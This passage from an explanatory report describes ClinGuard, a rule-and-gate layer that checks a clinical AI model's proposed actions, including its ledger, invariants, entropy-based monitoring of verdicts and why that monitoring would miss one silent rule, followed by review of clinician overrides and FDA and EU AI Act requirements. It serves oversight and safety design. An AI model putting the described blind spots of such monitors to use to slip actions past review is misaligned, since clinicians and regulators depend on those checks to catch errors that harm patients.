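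In the sample record, an assistant proposes sending a referral to a nursing facility without a required screening form. The verdict is "revise", with an instruction to attach the form. The record also lists two facilities that the assistant considered, with the reason for rejecting each. One was outside the patient's insurance network, and nobody had verified what care the other could provide.

Hospitals can adjust thresholds, deadlines and reviewers within set ranges, but five invariants apply everywhere:

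- The gates run before every action that changes something.
- Every claim has a pointer to its source.
- Unresolved uncertainty never leads to approval.
- The ledger contains every verdict.
- Every type of task has a named owner and an escalation route.

ClinGuard does not authorise an action if it can't write to the ledger. This prevents it from authorising actions without a record, but a ledger failure would block all authorisations, so a hospital needs a manual fallback.

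Wu and colleagues don't give a figure for the override ceiling, the override rate above which staff must loosen a threshold in shadow mode. A clinic might also want a floor, since an override rate of zero can mean that clinicians have stopped questioning the system.

ClinGuard also monitors the mix of verdicts through their entropy,

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of each verdict. H is zero if every verdict is the same, and a marked change from the usual level raises an alarm. This can detect a large fault, but probably not one silent rule. Suppose 80% of verdicts are pass, 15% revise, 1% block and 4% escalate, and that HEAD-1 accounts for 0.2 percentage points of the escalations. If HEAD-1 goes silent and those drafts pass, H falls from 0.638 to 0.632 (using natural logarithms). Counting how often each rule fires would make the failure obvious within weeks, provided the rule had worked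 in the first place.

Nobody has tested ClinGuard in live care. Wu and colleagues ran it on synthetic patients and on records from a research database, and planted five kinds of fault in proposed actions, such as an invented policy number or outdated patient data. The check expected to catch each fault did so for 91.1% of 1,000 faults in the synthetic set and 87.4% of 500 in the database set. The checks caught four of the five kinds at least 99% of the time, but caught missing prerequisites only 56.5% and 37.0% of the time, respectively, mostly because the proposals had already lacked the required form and set off the check before the fault was planted.

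Wu and colleagues derived the faults from the checks, so the results confirm that the checks work as designed but don't show how many naturally occurring errors ClinGuard would catch. ClinGuard also approved none of the 674 proposals in the load test, partly because the records lacked required forms, so the tests did not measure how safe its approvals are. A trial at Duke is planned. Three of the paper's authors are named as inventors on a related patent application.

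### Recording the clinician's response

A record that contains only "overridden" doesn't show whether a doctor exercised judgement or dismissed a warning unread. Zheng and colleagues treat an override as justified only if the rule allows exceptions and the record includes a reason and the authorised signer responsible for the decision. Any other override should be recorded as a failure, including every breach of a rule that allows no exceptions.

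In *OMP Domain Profile*, Adebayo, Apalowo and Makanjuola (2026) propose specific fields for these records. Their document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It is a proposal by three people at one company, Veridom, and not a standard. It expires on 7 October 2026 and carries the usual notice to cite such drafts only as work in progress. It also refers to two sections that it doesn't contain.

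The fields in the proposed record are still a useful checklist. The record identifies the reviewer by professional registration number and gives their qualification, the time of review and one of four outcomes: approved, modified, overridden or escalated to a specialist. An outside timestamp lets a regulator or court verify the record without access to the hospital's systems. Under the proposal, a qualified person must review every consequential clinical decision before it takes effect.

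The reviewer has to give an independent reason for modifying or overriding a recommendation, but not for approving one. That saves time, but a careful approval then looks the same in the record as a reflexive one. A clinic could ask for a short reason in a random sample of approvals, or record whether the reviewer opened the source note. Dr Lee's response in the trace is more informative than "approved" because it mentions the phone call and what the patient reported.

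### What US and EU rules require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision-support software as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts software that meets four criteria. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (current version 29 January 2026) gives FDA's nonbinding interpretation of them. One criterion is that the software must be intended to let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them. FDA takes this to mean that the software gives the user enough information about that basis, which a trace that only an auditor can open would not do.

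According to the law firm Frier Levitt, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and, in plain language, how the developers built and validated the algorithm. *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, from the law firm Katten, adds that the clinician should see relevant information about the patient, including what is unknown. For the constructed patient, that would include the unanswered question about signs of a stroke.

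Showing the basis for a recommendation may not be enough when time is short. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports FDA's position that a clinician may be unable to review the basis independently if a decision is time-critical, a term the agency has not defined. In an example close to the head-injury rule, FDA keeps oversight of software that recommends a care pathway for acute back pain after an injury, where a patient may need immediate treatment. It doesn't intend to enforce device requirements on software that does so for chronic back pain, if a clinician reviews the recommendation.

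The exemption is also limited to software for health professionals. FDA lists drug-interaction warnings to clinicians among the functions that can qualify, but software that gives recommendations to patients counts as a device. A clinic whose assistant writes to patients therefore can't assume the exemption applies, even if staff click "send".

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article doesn't prescribe a decision trace or mention rules that failed to fire, so a clinic that wants those records has to specify them itself.

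These duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates its entry into force to 27 July 2026. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator, gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 December 2027 |
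| AI covered by the product laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes Annex III systems as stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and Annex I systems as AI embedded in regulated products. Medical devices fall under Annex I, so the later date would apply to a rule layer that is part of a high-risk device. Adebayo and colleagues place medical AI in general under Annex III, so a clinic that relied on their draft could plan for the wrong date.
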